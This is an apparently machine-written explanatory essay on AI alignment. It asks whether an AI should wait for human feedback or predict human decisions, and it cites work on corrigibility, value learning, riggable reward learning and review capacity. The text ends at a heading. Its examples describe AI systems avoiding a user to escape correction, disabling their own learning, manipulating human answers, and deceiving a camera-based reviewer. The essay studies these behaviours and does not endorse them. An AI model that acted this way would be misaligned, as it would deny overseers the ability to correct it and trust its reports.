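# Should an AI wait for human feedback or predict human decisions when the world changes too fast to assess?

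## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Most of its methods depend at some point on human judgement. People look at what a system has done or proposes to do, and they approve it or correct it. This takes time, and a powerful AI may change its surroundings faster than people can judge the changes. Researchers disagree about what the AI should do then. It could keep asking people and wait for their answers, or it could act on a prediction of what they would decide. Alternatively, its designers could hold it back until it has learned human values well enough to act without asking. A further question is whether people should make some decisions themselves even if an AI could predict perfectly what they would choose.

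### A purchasing AI and a weekly board

Suppose a manufacturer hands its purchasing to an AI. Every hour, the AI compares prices, stocks and delivery times and moves orders between suppliers. The company's board judges these choices at a weekly meeting, so the AI can make up to 168 rounds of changes between meetings. By the time the directors ask on Monday why it dropped a valve maker the previous Tuesday, it has already rearranged many other orders around the new supplier, and the old supplier may have laid off its machinists.

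The AI's speed of action here is one round an hour. The board's assessment time is how long the directors need to notice a change, understand it and say whether they want it. The weekly meeting accounts for only part of that time. Daily meetings would catch some bad choices sooner, but if the new valves are cheap and crack after eight months, nobody can properly assess the switch until then.

It also matters whether the board can reverse a decision. The AI can switch back to the old paper supplier within the hour if the directors dislike the new one, but not to a valve maker that has closed. A decision is irreversible if later correction cannot undo its effects, and it can become irreversible while people are still assessing it.

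### Learning, asking and accepting correction

A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action, and the AI tries to make that number as large as it can. The purchasing AI might score a point for every dollar it saves and lose fifty points for every late delivery. This reward function leaves out forced labour, so an AI that maximises it has no reason to avoid suppliers who use forced labour. Rohin Shah writes in *What is ambitious value learning?* that even small errors in a hand-written specification can lead to bad results, so it may be better to learn the specification from data. Anca Dragan says in her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* that researchers used to pretend they could simply write down a perfect reward function, and then turned to learning one from human feedback.

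Value learning means having an AI infer what people want from what they do, say or approve, instead of writing its goal by hand. In one method, inverse reinforcement learning, the AI observes people's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike and colleagues, proposes first learning a reward function from the user's feedback and then training the AI to score well on it.

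An AI can learn this way once and then stop. For example, the purchasing AI could infer a reward function from ten years of board minutes and then run without further feedback. With continuing feedback, the AI keeps collecting new human judgements while it acts, and people keep correcting it. Deferring goes further, because the AI leaves a decision to a person and waits for the answer. If the purchasing AI adjusted to the board's comments every Monday but never held back an order, it would have continuing feedback without deferring.

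Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to keep people informed and able to correct it or switch it off. The researcher Paul Christiano uses the word very broadly. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he wants AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI, correct its mistakes, avoid unpleasant surprises, make better decisions and remain in effective control of his resources. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, uses a narrower definition, under which a goal is corrigible if it allows changes that people request through designated channels. Under either definition, a corrigible purchasing AI need not wait for the board before each order, but it must accept the board's corrections. Under Christiano's, it should also tell the directors about the valve maker before they read about it in the newspaper.

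### Ambitious and narrow value learning

In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano describes two ends of a spectrum for how much the AI has to learn. At the ambitious end, it learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes. It could keep pursuing Christiano's goals if he died tomorrow, or rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want if humanity disappeared. It might also pursue subgoals quite unlike his own for months or years, because it judged that they served his real aims better.

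At the narrow end, the AI learns the limited aims its user has now, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without adding new ones. It helps with these aims and may correct errors that the user would recognise as errors, but it doesn't try to replace his short-term goals with better ones of its own.

Christiano sees difficulties with both ambitious and narrow value learning. Ambitious value learning needs answers to questions on which people are unsure or contradict themselves, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's. It then has to extend those answers to technologies nobody has seen and to population ethics, which deals with choices about who will exist. He doubts that there is a single "what I want" in many of these cases, and he finds it unclear how to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power. Narrow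 value learning looks more tractable. But a clever enough machine could make much better long-term plans than humans can, and people will eventually want to use such plans. It isn't obvious that learning to help with tasks like appointments would make that possible.

Christiano still thought that researchers had dismissed the narrow approach too quickly. Some of people's present aims are far-reaching, such as staying in control of the AI systems they deploy, gaining resources, and better understanding what they want. An AI could use all its ingenuity to pursue those aims while leaving the hard questions about the far future open, and it could keep asking its users as circumstances changed. It might also help people deliberate with fewer mistakes or build very sophisticated plans one short-term step at a time. He expected this to make advanced AI much easier to control, though he added that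 nobody yet understood the relationship very well.

Shah defines narrow value learning differently, as learning that produces the behaviour people want within some domain, without any expectation that it will carry over to novel circumstances. The domain may be small (which food a person likes) or very large (a person's life goals), but if it grows to include every possible situation, the narrow method starts to look ambitious. Simple imitation of a human demonstrator counts as narrow on this definition. One commenter thought that Christiano's definition would exclude it, because that definition is based on instrumental aims. Shah agreed that the definitions differed but thought they pointed at the same thing. They share enough for most purposes. In both, the AI learns people's present, limited aims well enough to help with them, and nobody relies on the result in new situations.

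His account of the ambitious kind is also more abstract than Christiano's. In *What is ambitious value learning?* he treats it as an attempt to define the right behaviour, setting aside practical limits. He assumes unlimited computing power and data, including data on what a person would do in a simulated world with fake memories of the life that led there. Even complete success would leave practical problems, such as an AI that acts on its estimate of human values before the estimate has settled.

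Another commenter on Shah's posts noticed that the discussion was running two questions together. One is whether a method depends on feedback. The other is whether it tries to learn all of a person's values or only some of them. That makes a grid of four possibilities, which the purchasing case can fill in:

| | Learns all of a person's values | Learns only some of them |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on feedback | The AI works out what the directors want the company to become, and revises its conclusions after each meeting | The AI learns which suppliers the directors trust, and updates the list after each meeting |
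| Does not depend on feedback | The AI studies the directors once, and could then run the company after they have all died | The AI learns this year's buying rules from old orders, and follows them from then on |

Christiano's AI that outlives its user belongs at the bottom left. Shah replied that he was mainly concerned with the bottom right. He argued that over a long enough time, say centuries, an AI that has learned only people's present aims needs feedback to stay on track, because those aims change. He drew an analogy with control theory, the engineering of systems that correct themselves as they run.

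### Predicting a decision is not the same as learning values

A predicted decision is the AI's estimate of what a given person or group would decide if asked under stated conditions. The conditions are part of the definition because they can change the decision. A board's directors might keep the valve maker after an hour with its owner but drop it after five minutes with a price list, so a prediction has to specify which meeting it is about. Value learning tries to learn what makes an outcome good for the board, which can differ from what the board would decide. The directors' votes are only evidence of what is good for the board, since they might vote when they are tired or without a fact that the AI has.

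In the podcast interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (Future of Life Institute, 2018), Shah gave the example of a graduate student who procrastinates, works frantically as a deadline approaches, and misses it. An AI that only predicts behaviour should forecast that the student will miss the next deadline too. An AI that infers values on the assumption that people pursue their goals perfectly might conclude that graduate students like missing deadlines. It should instead conclude that the student plans badly and could use some help.

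Even perfect predictions of a person's choices wouldn't be enough to show what the person wants. Suppose Shah chooses an apple over an orange. He may like apples, or he may like oranges and have a bias that makes him choose the opposite of what he wants. Both explanations fit everything he does, so an AI could predict his every choice and still not know which fruit he likes, unless it assumed something about how people make mistakes. An AI could also know exactly what the directors care about and still mispredict Monday's vote because it didn't know that two of them would be ill.

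"Values" is ambiguous here. In the same interview, Shah distinguishes people's aims in their present surroundings from something much larger that would determine what they should want in any surroundings. He thinks everyday speech usually means the former. His example is equality in voting. Most people who believe in one vote each haven't considered a future in which someone could run as software, make millions of copies of himself and win every election. Someone who hopes to learn human values in advance needs to know whether these people already have a value that covers this case or will have to form one, though this isn't necessary for predicting next Monday's vote.

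### The three answers

An AI that keeps asking for feedback collects new human judgements as it works and defers to people on serious decisions. The purchasing AI would hold its larger changes until Monday, or slow down to a pace the directors could follow. This approach doesn't require people to foresee everything, provided they can notice mistakes and correct them.

An AI that acts on predicted decisions estimates what the directors would say about the valve maker if they had the facts and enough time, and it places the order within the hour instead of waiting for Monday. The board can still check the estimates afterwards, but its meeting schedule no longer limits how fast the AI can act.

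The remaining answer is for designers to make sure that the AI understands what people value, and how those values extend to unfamiliar situations, before they let it act with much power. The AI would then forgo some savings because it understood what was wrong with them, without needing to ask anyone.

Nothing stops a designer from mixing these. The purchasing AI could predict the board's view on paper clips and ask about valves.

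### Who set out the debate

Much of this thinking developed in essays and comment threads rather than in journals. Christiano's essays from about 2015 defined the ambitious and narrow ends of the spectrum, and he published his account of corrigibility in June 2017. He believed that Eliezer Yudkowsky had introduced that idea to AI and that Robert Miles had named it. Shah's sequence of forum posts on value learning, which included an essay by Christiano, ran from late 2018 to February 2019. Early on, he wrote that ambitious value learning was difficult and probably the wrong target. He then told the Future of Life Institute that he preferred AIs that do what people want at the moment and then change along with them. By January he had moved on to narrow methods and feedback.

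Stuart Armstrong argued in October 2021 that a very powerful AI cannot be safe without a good grasp of human values. Shah disputed this in the replies, and Wei Dai, another regular participant in these forums, challenged Shah with a series of hard cases. Armstrong was by then working on how to extend a concept to situations where the old examples no longer determine its meaning. He discussed this work a year later in AXRP's episode 18, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022).

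The argument has since turned to how people can oversee systems whose work they find hard to check. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) propose combining human and AI judgement to oversee such systems. In the accompanying forum post, *Human AI Complementarity*, Sophie Bridgers, Shah and two co-authors wrote that people will probably have to continue giving input because human values keep changing. A commenter objected that an AI good enough at predicting a human committee's decisions would not need the committee to meet. Bridgers asked how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate.

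## Learning values from continuing feedback

Shah's case for continuing feedback starts with a self-driving car that has to get from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors. Its programmers would have to work out every turn of the wheel before it set off. They could do this only if they predicted the weather, the movements of every other car, the friction on each stretch of road and the exact effect of pressing the accelerator. Some of those predictions would be slightly off, so the car would drift a few centimetres towards the shoulder and take the next bend from the wrong place, and the errors would compound along the route. Sensors make the programmers' job much easier, because the car only has to keep pointing roughly the right way and correct itself as it goes.

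Proofs in control theory support this. For motion tasks especially, engineers can build a controller that provably reaches its goal safely even if an adversary pushes against it, as long as the adversary's force is limited. Shah says that without sensors, nobody can give such a guarantee in most environments, because nearly any fixed plan would fail under some push.

He then applies the comparison to human values. An AI that learned values once and acted on them from then on would need to know in advance how to behave in every situation, including ones no human had ever considered. In the analogy, new information about what people want corresponds to the sensors, and changes in people's values as they encounter new technologies and surroundings correspond to the disturbance. He therefore thinks narrow value learning needs feedback over long periods.

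### How far a fixed plan can drift

A simple model, not taken from Shah, shows how much correction matters. Suppose a single number describes what people want, such as the percentage above the lowest price that the purchasing AI's board would pay for a reliable supplier, and that this number can shift by at most δ in each step. An AI that learned the number perfectly at the start and never updated it could be wrong by Tδ after T steps. If it learns the current number every k steps instead, its error stays within kδ however long it runs. If people's answers are off by up to ε, the limit becomes kδ + ε.

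Say the board's figure can move by one percentage point a week. After two years, a fixed plan could be off by 104 points if every shift went the same way, whereas an AI that checks every four weeks is never off by more than four. If the figure moved up or down by a point at random each week, many of the shifts would cancel. The fixed plan's typical error after two years would then be about ten points (the square root of 104), and it would keep growing.

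The limit applies only to the error in the AI's current target, not to the harm the AI has already done while its target was slightly off. Late feedback adds to the error.

Shah asks only that any alignment proposal have some way to bring in information about what people want in radically different circumstances. He doesn't conclude that people must steer the AI every few moments. Nor does he require the AI to ask explicit questions, since it might keep up with people's wishes because that is an effective way to help them. He applies his requirement even to schemes that would consult simulated people, who would have to go through experiences like those of real people to give good feedback.

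### Why the obvious design avoids correction

The obvious way to build in feedback is to have the AI keep a running estimate of the reward function, update it whenever people respond, and choose each action by the latest estimate. Shah points out that disabling the part that learns would probably always score very well by the current estimate, because the AI would then keep pursuing that estimate indefinitely. In effect, the design gives the AI a reason to prevent any change it expects to the reward function.

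Christiano describes an example on Arbital in which a robot has to deliver an item from a store. The robot assigns a 60% probability to the user wanting the item at home and 40% to her wanting it at the office. Delivering it to the right place is worth 1, and to the wrong place 0. The robot picks the reward function that best explains what it has seen so far, which is "home", and maximises it. One of its routes home passes the restaurant where the user is eating lunch. If she sees the robot heading for her house and wants the item at work, she can say so, and the robot can understand her.

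The robot takes a detour to avoid the user. Reaching the house by another road always scores 1 under the "home" function. Driving past the restaurant scores only 0.6 on average, because there is a 40% chance that she will redirect the item to the office, which scores 0. The robot will therefore accept any detour with a penalty below 0.4. However, the route past the restaurant always gets the item where she wants it, while the detour does so only 60% of the time.

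Having the robot average the two reward functions, so that home counts for 0.6 and the office for 0.4, doesn't help. The detour then scores 0.6, while the restaurant route scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The robot still avoids the user because it values an office delivery at 0.4 even when she has just told it that she wants the office. It will, however, give up less reward to avoid her.

A robot that ignored the feedback would do no better. It would carry the item home however much the user protested, and it would still take the detour to avoid her if she might switch it off. A robot that accepts feedback but doesn't foresee that its reward function will change has no reason to avoid the user or to look for her. Christiano says it is easy to construct cases where such a robot goes round in circles and achieves nothing.

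Designers can often avoid these problems by having the machine learn a task from an expert's demonstration before carrying it out. But an AI that asks its users questions when it is unsure has to learn while it acts.

### Learning what people think of the process

Christiano suggested two repairs and thought designers would need at least one of them. One is for the robot to learn how its user thinks it should work, as well as where she wants her deliveries. If asked whether the robot should avoid her so that she couldn't correct it, she would obviously say no. The robot can learn this the same way it learns her other preferences.

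Christiano accepted that the robot would then no longer be learning human values as such, since the user has no fundamental interest in the process a robot uses. It would instead learn something more like a set of robust instructions. An AI that imitates its user would fit this description, as would one that takes whatever action its user would approve of. Such an AI would still stop to ask when the answer was worth the trouble, because its user would think it should.

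A contributor to another discussion on Arbital hoped to handle many safety problems this way. People would reject plans with huge side effects, and the AI would learn to avoid them, so researchers wouldn't have to solve the problem by hand. Yudkowsky replied that he was nervous about whether anyone could test this before it became critical. A toy system might appear to have learned the concept only because its test problems were like its training problems. A commenter on Shah's argument proposed a blunter version, in which people's disapproval of tampering with the learning system would outweigh anything the AI could gain by tampering. Shah hadn't thought of this and found it promising.

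### Treating what is valuable as a fixed unknown

Christiano's other fix is to give the robot one permanent but indirect definition of its goal. The robot then treats what is valuable as an ordinary question of fact that it can't yet answer, and treats everything it observes as evidence. He credited the idea to Daniel Dewey. According to the forum entry *value learning*, Dewey proposed giving an agent a pool of possible utility functions (rules that score outcomes, much as reward functions do), each with a probability that depends on the agent's interactions so far.

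The evidence has to include observations the robot hasn't made yet, because counting only past observations gives the simple design again. When future observations count too, an answer of "office" means the office was the right place all along, so taking the item there scores 1. The restaurant route is now worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1, and the detour is worth 0.6. The robot will therefore give up to 0.4 of its score to find the user, the same amount the simple version would have given up to avoid her.

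Christiano found this repair intuitively more attractive, and relatively easy to implement in simple domains. But a realistic AI couldn't calculate the probability of every possible account of what its user values, and he thought this made the approach more complicated and philosophically subtle. He thought learning preferences about the process was more ad hoc but much easier to combine with limited memory and approximate reasoning. He didn't think the problem was a serious obstacle to value learning, and having two reasonable options made him more optimistic.

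The unknown fact can be fixed even though Shah's argument depends on values that change, because the fact can be a rule. For example, "office on weekdays, home at weekends" is a single fixed fact about a user whose wishes change twice a week. It is harder to say what the fixed fact would be when the AI's own actions change what people want.

Uncertainty about values may also fail to make an AI defer. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, examines a model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which AI agents always defer to humans because they are uncertain about human preferences. Neth argues that an AI might not defer, either because it does not value learning or because it is not certain to learn people's actual preferences. The delivery robot looks for its user only because the example assumes that it both values information and expects her answer to be right.

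### When the AI can influence the answer

An AI that benefits from a person's answer may benefit even more if the answer is one it can easily act on. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, traced this to a conflict between learning future values and following current ones, which gives an agent a motive to manipulate the learning process. He applied the point to Christiano's robot in the comments under his forum post *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016). Suppose the robot loses points for the energy it uses, and going to the office takes more energy than going to the user's home. Suppose also that its designers have defined "the user wants home delivery" as "the user says so if asked". The robot can then ask the user what she wants, but it scores highest if it forces her to say "home".

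Christiano answered with a condition that rules this out. The AI's beliefs about values must form a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value, and they must do so whatever actions the AI takes. If b is the AI's present belief, b′ is its belief after it acts and hears the answer, and a is any action open to it, the condition is

E[b′ | a] = b for every a.

The robot's belief in "home" is 60%. If it asks a neutral question and trusts the reply, it expects to end at 100% six times in ten and at 0% four times in ten, which averages 60%. Suppose it finds a wording that makes nine users in ten say "home". If it takes the reply at face value, its expected belief jumps to 90% before it has learned anything, so the condition fails. If it allowed for the effect of its wording, it would treat that "home" as weak evidence, and its expected belief would return to 60%.

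Christiano said that the condition holds if the user's values don't depend causally on anything the AI does, for instance if they were fixed before it first acted. What the user says is then evidence of preferences they already had. He couldn't construct a Bayesian agent (one that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability) that would manipulate people in the way Armstrong feared. An agent that modeled its effect on the user's answer would discount that answer, and an agent that didn't would have no reason to change its actions to get a particular answer.

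Armstrong replied that such a model is hard to build and that most proposals for value learning violate the condition. He was "pretty sure" that methods based on approval do too. He described an AI that assumes humans are perfectly rational. If it threatens someone with a gun and orders them to report that they are maximally happy, it will conclude that they really like being threatened. The AI follows the rules of probability when it updates, but its assumption about human behaviour is absurd. Christiano thought the problem was a badly specified model, and he agreed that specifying it well is very difficult.

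Armstrong later formalised the condition with Leike and other colleagues at DeepMind in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). They call a learning process "unriggable" if the AI's actions don't change the reward function it should expect, on average, to end up with. In their example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever the parent says. Banking yields a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If both parents would give the same answer, asking either one reveals that answer. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. Even if asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either reward function, the child will still ask her, for a total of 9 instead of 1.

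The researchers trained a software agent on a version of this problem in a grid of twelve squares, with money on one side of the agent and a stethoscope on the other. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. Its rules gave equal weight to both careers until it asked, so it went straight to the money. This scored 4.9 points under its own rules but −0.1 under the "doctor" reward function. A comparison agent was rewarded according to what the mother would say if asked, whether or not it asked her. It took the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

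Even an unriggable process can go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that plays white if a coin lands heads and black if it lands tails, and gets its reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the two rewards, so that it gets its reward if its opponent wins. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the swap doesn't change their average. But the program now has to lose to get its reward, which is much easier than winning.

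They therefore define a stronger condition, "uninfluenceable", under which the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the AI can only discover. Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened without the AI. For example, if the designers tell an AI to maximise whatever reward someone writes on a note in an hour's time, the AI can write the note itself. If they instead tell it to maximise the reward someone would have written if the AI had never been switched on, it gains nothing by forging the note.

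Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, which is a problem for continuing feedback. To avoid this, designers would have to settle a great deal beforehand, down to what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". *Learning and manipulating learning*, a forum post on the same two conditions, calls it tricky to design a process that captures any variable in the outside world, let alone the correct one. With those details fixed, people could still answer the AI's questions. But if they could also change how it interprets their answers, the AI might have an incentive to influence those changes. The interpretation is also what people would most need to correct if the designers had got it wrong. Armstrong and colleagues left open whether some "almost unriggable" process could be a workable compromise.

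### Questions people cannot answer

Even if an AI couldn't steer people's answers, people would still have to be able to give good ones. Shah considers what happens if AI systems outthink people so far that the systems need feedback on scenarios too hard for anyone to comprehend. He is optimistic, arguing that if the questions are that difficult, people have probably already dealt with all the simple parts of the reward function, and so have probably averted the threat to human survival. If people do need to answer the hard questions accurately, he argues, more powerful AI can give them better tools for understanding the questions. One such tool is recursive reward modelling, in which people judge a difficult task with help from AI systems they have already trained on easier ones. Shah also mentions brain enhancement, and uploading people so that they could have bigger "brains".

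The argument about simple parts is the weaker of his replies, because hard questions can come up before the AI has learned the simple parts. In its first week, the purchasing AI might ask about a financing contract that no director can understand, before anyone has told it to avoid forced labour.

One commenter doubted that a much smarter AI should obey human feedback at all, noting that parents consider a child's wish for unlimited chocolate but don't grant it. Another replied that parents mainly pursue their own aims, and that Shah's approach is safer because the AI's aims would come from humans.

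Shah admits that his analogy fails in another way. In control theory, someone knows the route and only has to keep the car on it. With AI, even the humans don't know the goal, so they may not always give adequate feedback. Shah offers no comparable reassurance about this problem. He says designers will also have to manage the process by which people learn what they want, and he lists manipulation as one of the dangers.

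Wei Dai had raised a related worry in the thread under Armstrong's post. AI first helped with activities that people understand mathematically, such as chess and finding proofs. He expected moral philosophy to be among the last to benefit, because it is hard to say what people are doing when they try to work out their values, or how they would recognise a correct solution. Christiano tentatively thought that philosophical errors would do modest harm over the next "subjective century", but he was much more confident that researchers should treat the problem separately from controlling AI.

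### Experiments on feedback during training

The closest experimental evidence comes from language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward function, or reward model, to people's choices between pairs of responses, then use it to train the language model. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the method offline if developers have only preferences they collected beforehand, and online if they can collect more during training.

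*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compared offline and online training on a Gemma language model with nine billion parameters. For each of 200,000 training prompts, on subjects such as writing, coding and maths, the model wrote two responses and received one choice between them. In the offline version, the original model wrote all the responses, and the researchers trained it only after gathering all the choices. In the online version, they updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices, so each choice was between responses from the latest version of the model.

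Their most efficient version also selected its questions. It generated sixteen responses to each prompt and asked about the two on which the estimates of a hundred small networks disagreed most. For a prompt asking whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative, the most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral", and the least informative was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment".

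This version needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline method's performance with 200,000, a more than tenfold gain in data efficiency. The researchers also project a 1,000-fold gain at a million choices, but they got this figure by extending their curves well beyond the data.

The researchers simulated all of these human choices with a reward model, which they had based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. They used the same reward model to judge the results. Its preferences stayed the same, so the gain cannot have come from keeping up with changing values. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that feedback is more useful when it concerns the AI's current behaviour and current uncertainties.

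It also provides little evidence about AI agents acting in the world. The model answered isolated prompts during training, and its responses had no consequences for anyone. It couldn't place an order while waiting for the simulator's choice, or pressure the simulator to choose differently. Asghari and colleagues leave long conversations and agents, whose actions can have delayed consequences, to future work. They also expect comparing responses to become too hard for people as AI becomes more capable, and suggest that a person might instead check an AI's explanation of why one response is better.

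An earlier experiment found that online training had an advantage even without new human judgements. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained a preference model on a fixed set of comparisons, then used it to evaluate the language model's new responses during training. Their offline method trained the language model directly on the same comparisons. On four datasets, the online method generally performed better for the same amount of drift from the starting model, and its best results were higher. Both methods got worse with too much training because they were optimising an imperfect stand-in for what people preferred.

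Tang and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap between online and offline training. Neither the wider variety of the online responses nor the quality of the offline ones convincingly explained it, and larger models didn't remove it. Offline training improved when its data resembled the starting model's own responses, as the data does in the first stage of online training. The benefit of online training here came from giving the preference model new behaviour to judge. An AI could keep producing new behaviour while its information about people grew steadily older.

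Offline training remains attractive because it is simpler and cheaper. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) accepts that online learning may often produce better results but defends further work on offline methods. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes a way to train research agents offline, which avoids the high cost of online training. It uses about 21,000 pairs of recorded attempts, scored by a language model rather than a person.

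Other researchers try to learn more from each new answer. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, propose asking about the uncertainties that matter most for improving the AI's behaviour. In a simplified model, they show that the AI's average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) combines stored preferences, even those of a mediocre expert, with ratings that arrive during training. According to the paper, fresh samples of the AI's own behaviour become crucial when the best behaviour is far from the AI's starting behaviour.

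## When the AI changes the world faster than people can assess it

In those experiments, nothing else changed while the training process waited for a judgement. An AI that acts in the world may keep working while people are still thinking. This leads to a serious objection to relying on continuing feedback:

1. Human correction keeps an AI on track only if it arrives before the AI's errors grow too large to accept.
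2. A more powerful AI changes more in a day, so its errors can reach that size sooner.
3. The time people need to assess a change shrinks much less, if it shrinks at all.
4. Beyond some level of power, correction therefore comes too late.

Someone who rejects the conclusion will probably deny that errors have to grow faster as the AI becomes more powerful, or that the time people need for assessment is so hard to shorten. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is pessimistic about how fast governments can move. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. In four years, AI models have gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Some assessment time also doesn't depend on how fast people think. A cleverer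 board would still have to wait eight months for the cheap valves to crack, unless it found a test that revealed the fault sooner.

### Adding delay to the error limit

The earlier model of drift assumed that people answer as soon as the AI checks with them. If they take time to answer, the limit becomes

worst error = r × (k + d),

where r is the rate at which the AI's conduct moves away from what people would want, k is the time between reviews, and d is the time people take to answer. A bad change made just after one review stays in place for k until the next one, and then for another d while people make up their minds.

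Suppose a company can tolerate up to 2 per cent of its purchasing budget going to suppliers the board would reject. As the AI drifts, that share grows by 0.1 percentage points a day. The board reviews the AI's work weekly, and the directors need two days to answer. The share can therefore reach 0.1 × (7 + 2) = 0.9 per cent before the AI is corrected, which is acceptable. If the AI drifts ten times as fast and the board keeps its schedule, the share can reach 9 per cent, which is over the limit.

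If the AI drifts by one unit a day, holding more meetings can't bring the worst error below the company's limit of 2, because the directors take two days to answer. With daily reviews the worst error is still 1 × (1 + 2) = 3, and even if the directors watched the AI continuously, it would be 2. On the original weekly schedule, the company stays within its limit only if the AI drifts by at most 2/9, or about 0.22, units a day, a little over twice its first speed.

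The rate r measures only unwanted change, so an AI that places ten times as many orders but makes a tenth as many mistakes per order still drifts by 0.1 units a day. This is a gap in the objection, since a more capable AI might also understand its users better. But the board can't assume that mistakes have become rarer. It has to check by assessing many of the AI's decisions, which also takes time. The formula also covers only errors that the board can undo.

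### Delay, volume and difficulty

Slow answers are only one reason review can fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that speed, complexity and the volume of decisions can all undermine it. These problems need different remedies.

In the 2010 Flash Crash, high-frequency trading algorithms fell into a feedback loop and sent prices crashing within minutes, as Tallinn and Ngo recount in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*. The algorithms were simple by the standards of modern machine learning, and anyone could see that prices were falling. The main problem was that people hardly had time to work out why and step in.

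Having too many decisions to assess is a problem even when each one is easy and none is urgent. If the board can properly assess 20 of the purchasing AI's 168 weekly rounds of changes, the backlog grows by 148 a week. After a year it stands at 7,696 rounds, more than seven years' work. The answering time d grows with the queue instead of staying at two days, so the board will leave most rounds unchecked or approve them without reading.

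Sending people more decisions can therefore make an AI less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical guards, programs that choose which of an AI agent's actions need human approval. One sends its reviewer five actions a day and the other sends five hundred. The second guard's routine requests use up the attention its reviewer needs to catch a dangerous action, even though that guard looks more careful. The paper supports this with a model of tired reviewers, not with experiments on people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition oversight saturation and describes how it develops: reviewers come to trust the machine's output too much, start approving repeated requests by reflex, and may eventually lose the skills they need to review the work. This can go on for a long time before a failure exposes it.

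Some decisions are too hard for people to judge no matter how much time they have. Experts already struggle to tell an AI's blunders from its brilliant moves in chess and Go, according to Tallinn and Ngo. They also describe an experiment in which a person rewarded an AI for grasping a ball with a robotic claw. The AI learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping. Another hour with the same camera view would have helped the person little, but a second camera would have shown that the claw wasn't holding the ball. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes a similar point about today's agents, whose records are long, dense and scattered across components that can change or disappear.

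### What happened when code outran its reviewers

Software companies offer some of the best evidence on volume, because programmers normally check each other's changes before adding them to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

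By then, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of human reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many requests to handle, and the median request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61. The share of requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

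The human reviews also became less thorough. The share of requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. This largely fits the speed objection, since careful review hardly grew while the amount of work tripled.

However, the researchers didn't find the damage that the objection also predicts. The share of requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after submitting an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that their measures miss undetected defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The company had also moved much of its review to machines, so the results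 can't show what would have happened if code had been written faster than people and machines together could review it. The study covered only one company, where conditions were unusually favourable for AI.

In the interviews and observations reported in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers supervising coding agents mostly skimmed. They used the agent's plan to judge what it had done, and passing tests to judge whether the code was correct. The paper defends these habits as necessary adaptations, since nobody could follow everything the agents did. The habits work only as long as the plan matches what the agent did and the tests catch errors.

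The pressure at AI companies may be even greater. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code a day as two years earlier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

### Change that the AI doesn't control

So far the AI has been the only source of change. If that were always so, it could keep within any tolerance by doing less. But rivals change the world too, and then r has two parts:

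r = r(own) + r(others).

Suppose a competitor's AI starts buying up capacity at the valve makers, and this alone makes the company's arrangements worse by 0.3 units a day. With weekly reviews and answers that take two days, the error reaches 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 even if the company's own AI does nothing, so waiting no longer keeps the company within its tolerance of 2. The board could still shorten its delay, but only an agreement with the competitor, or a rule that binds both companies, would reduce the daily rate of 0.3.

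If an AI causes most of the change itself, the speed objection shows only that the AI should be slower or more accurate. The objection is much stronger when many AIs compete, because if one AI waits for people, the others will decide the outcome without it.

### Slowing the AI

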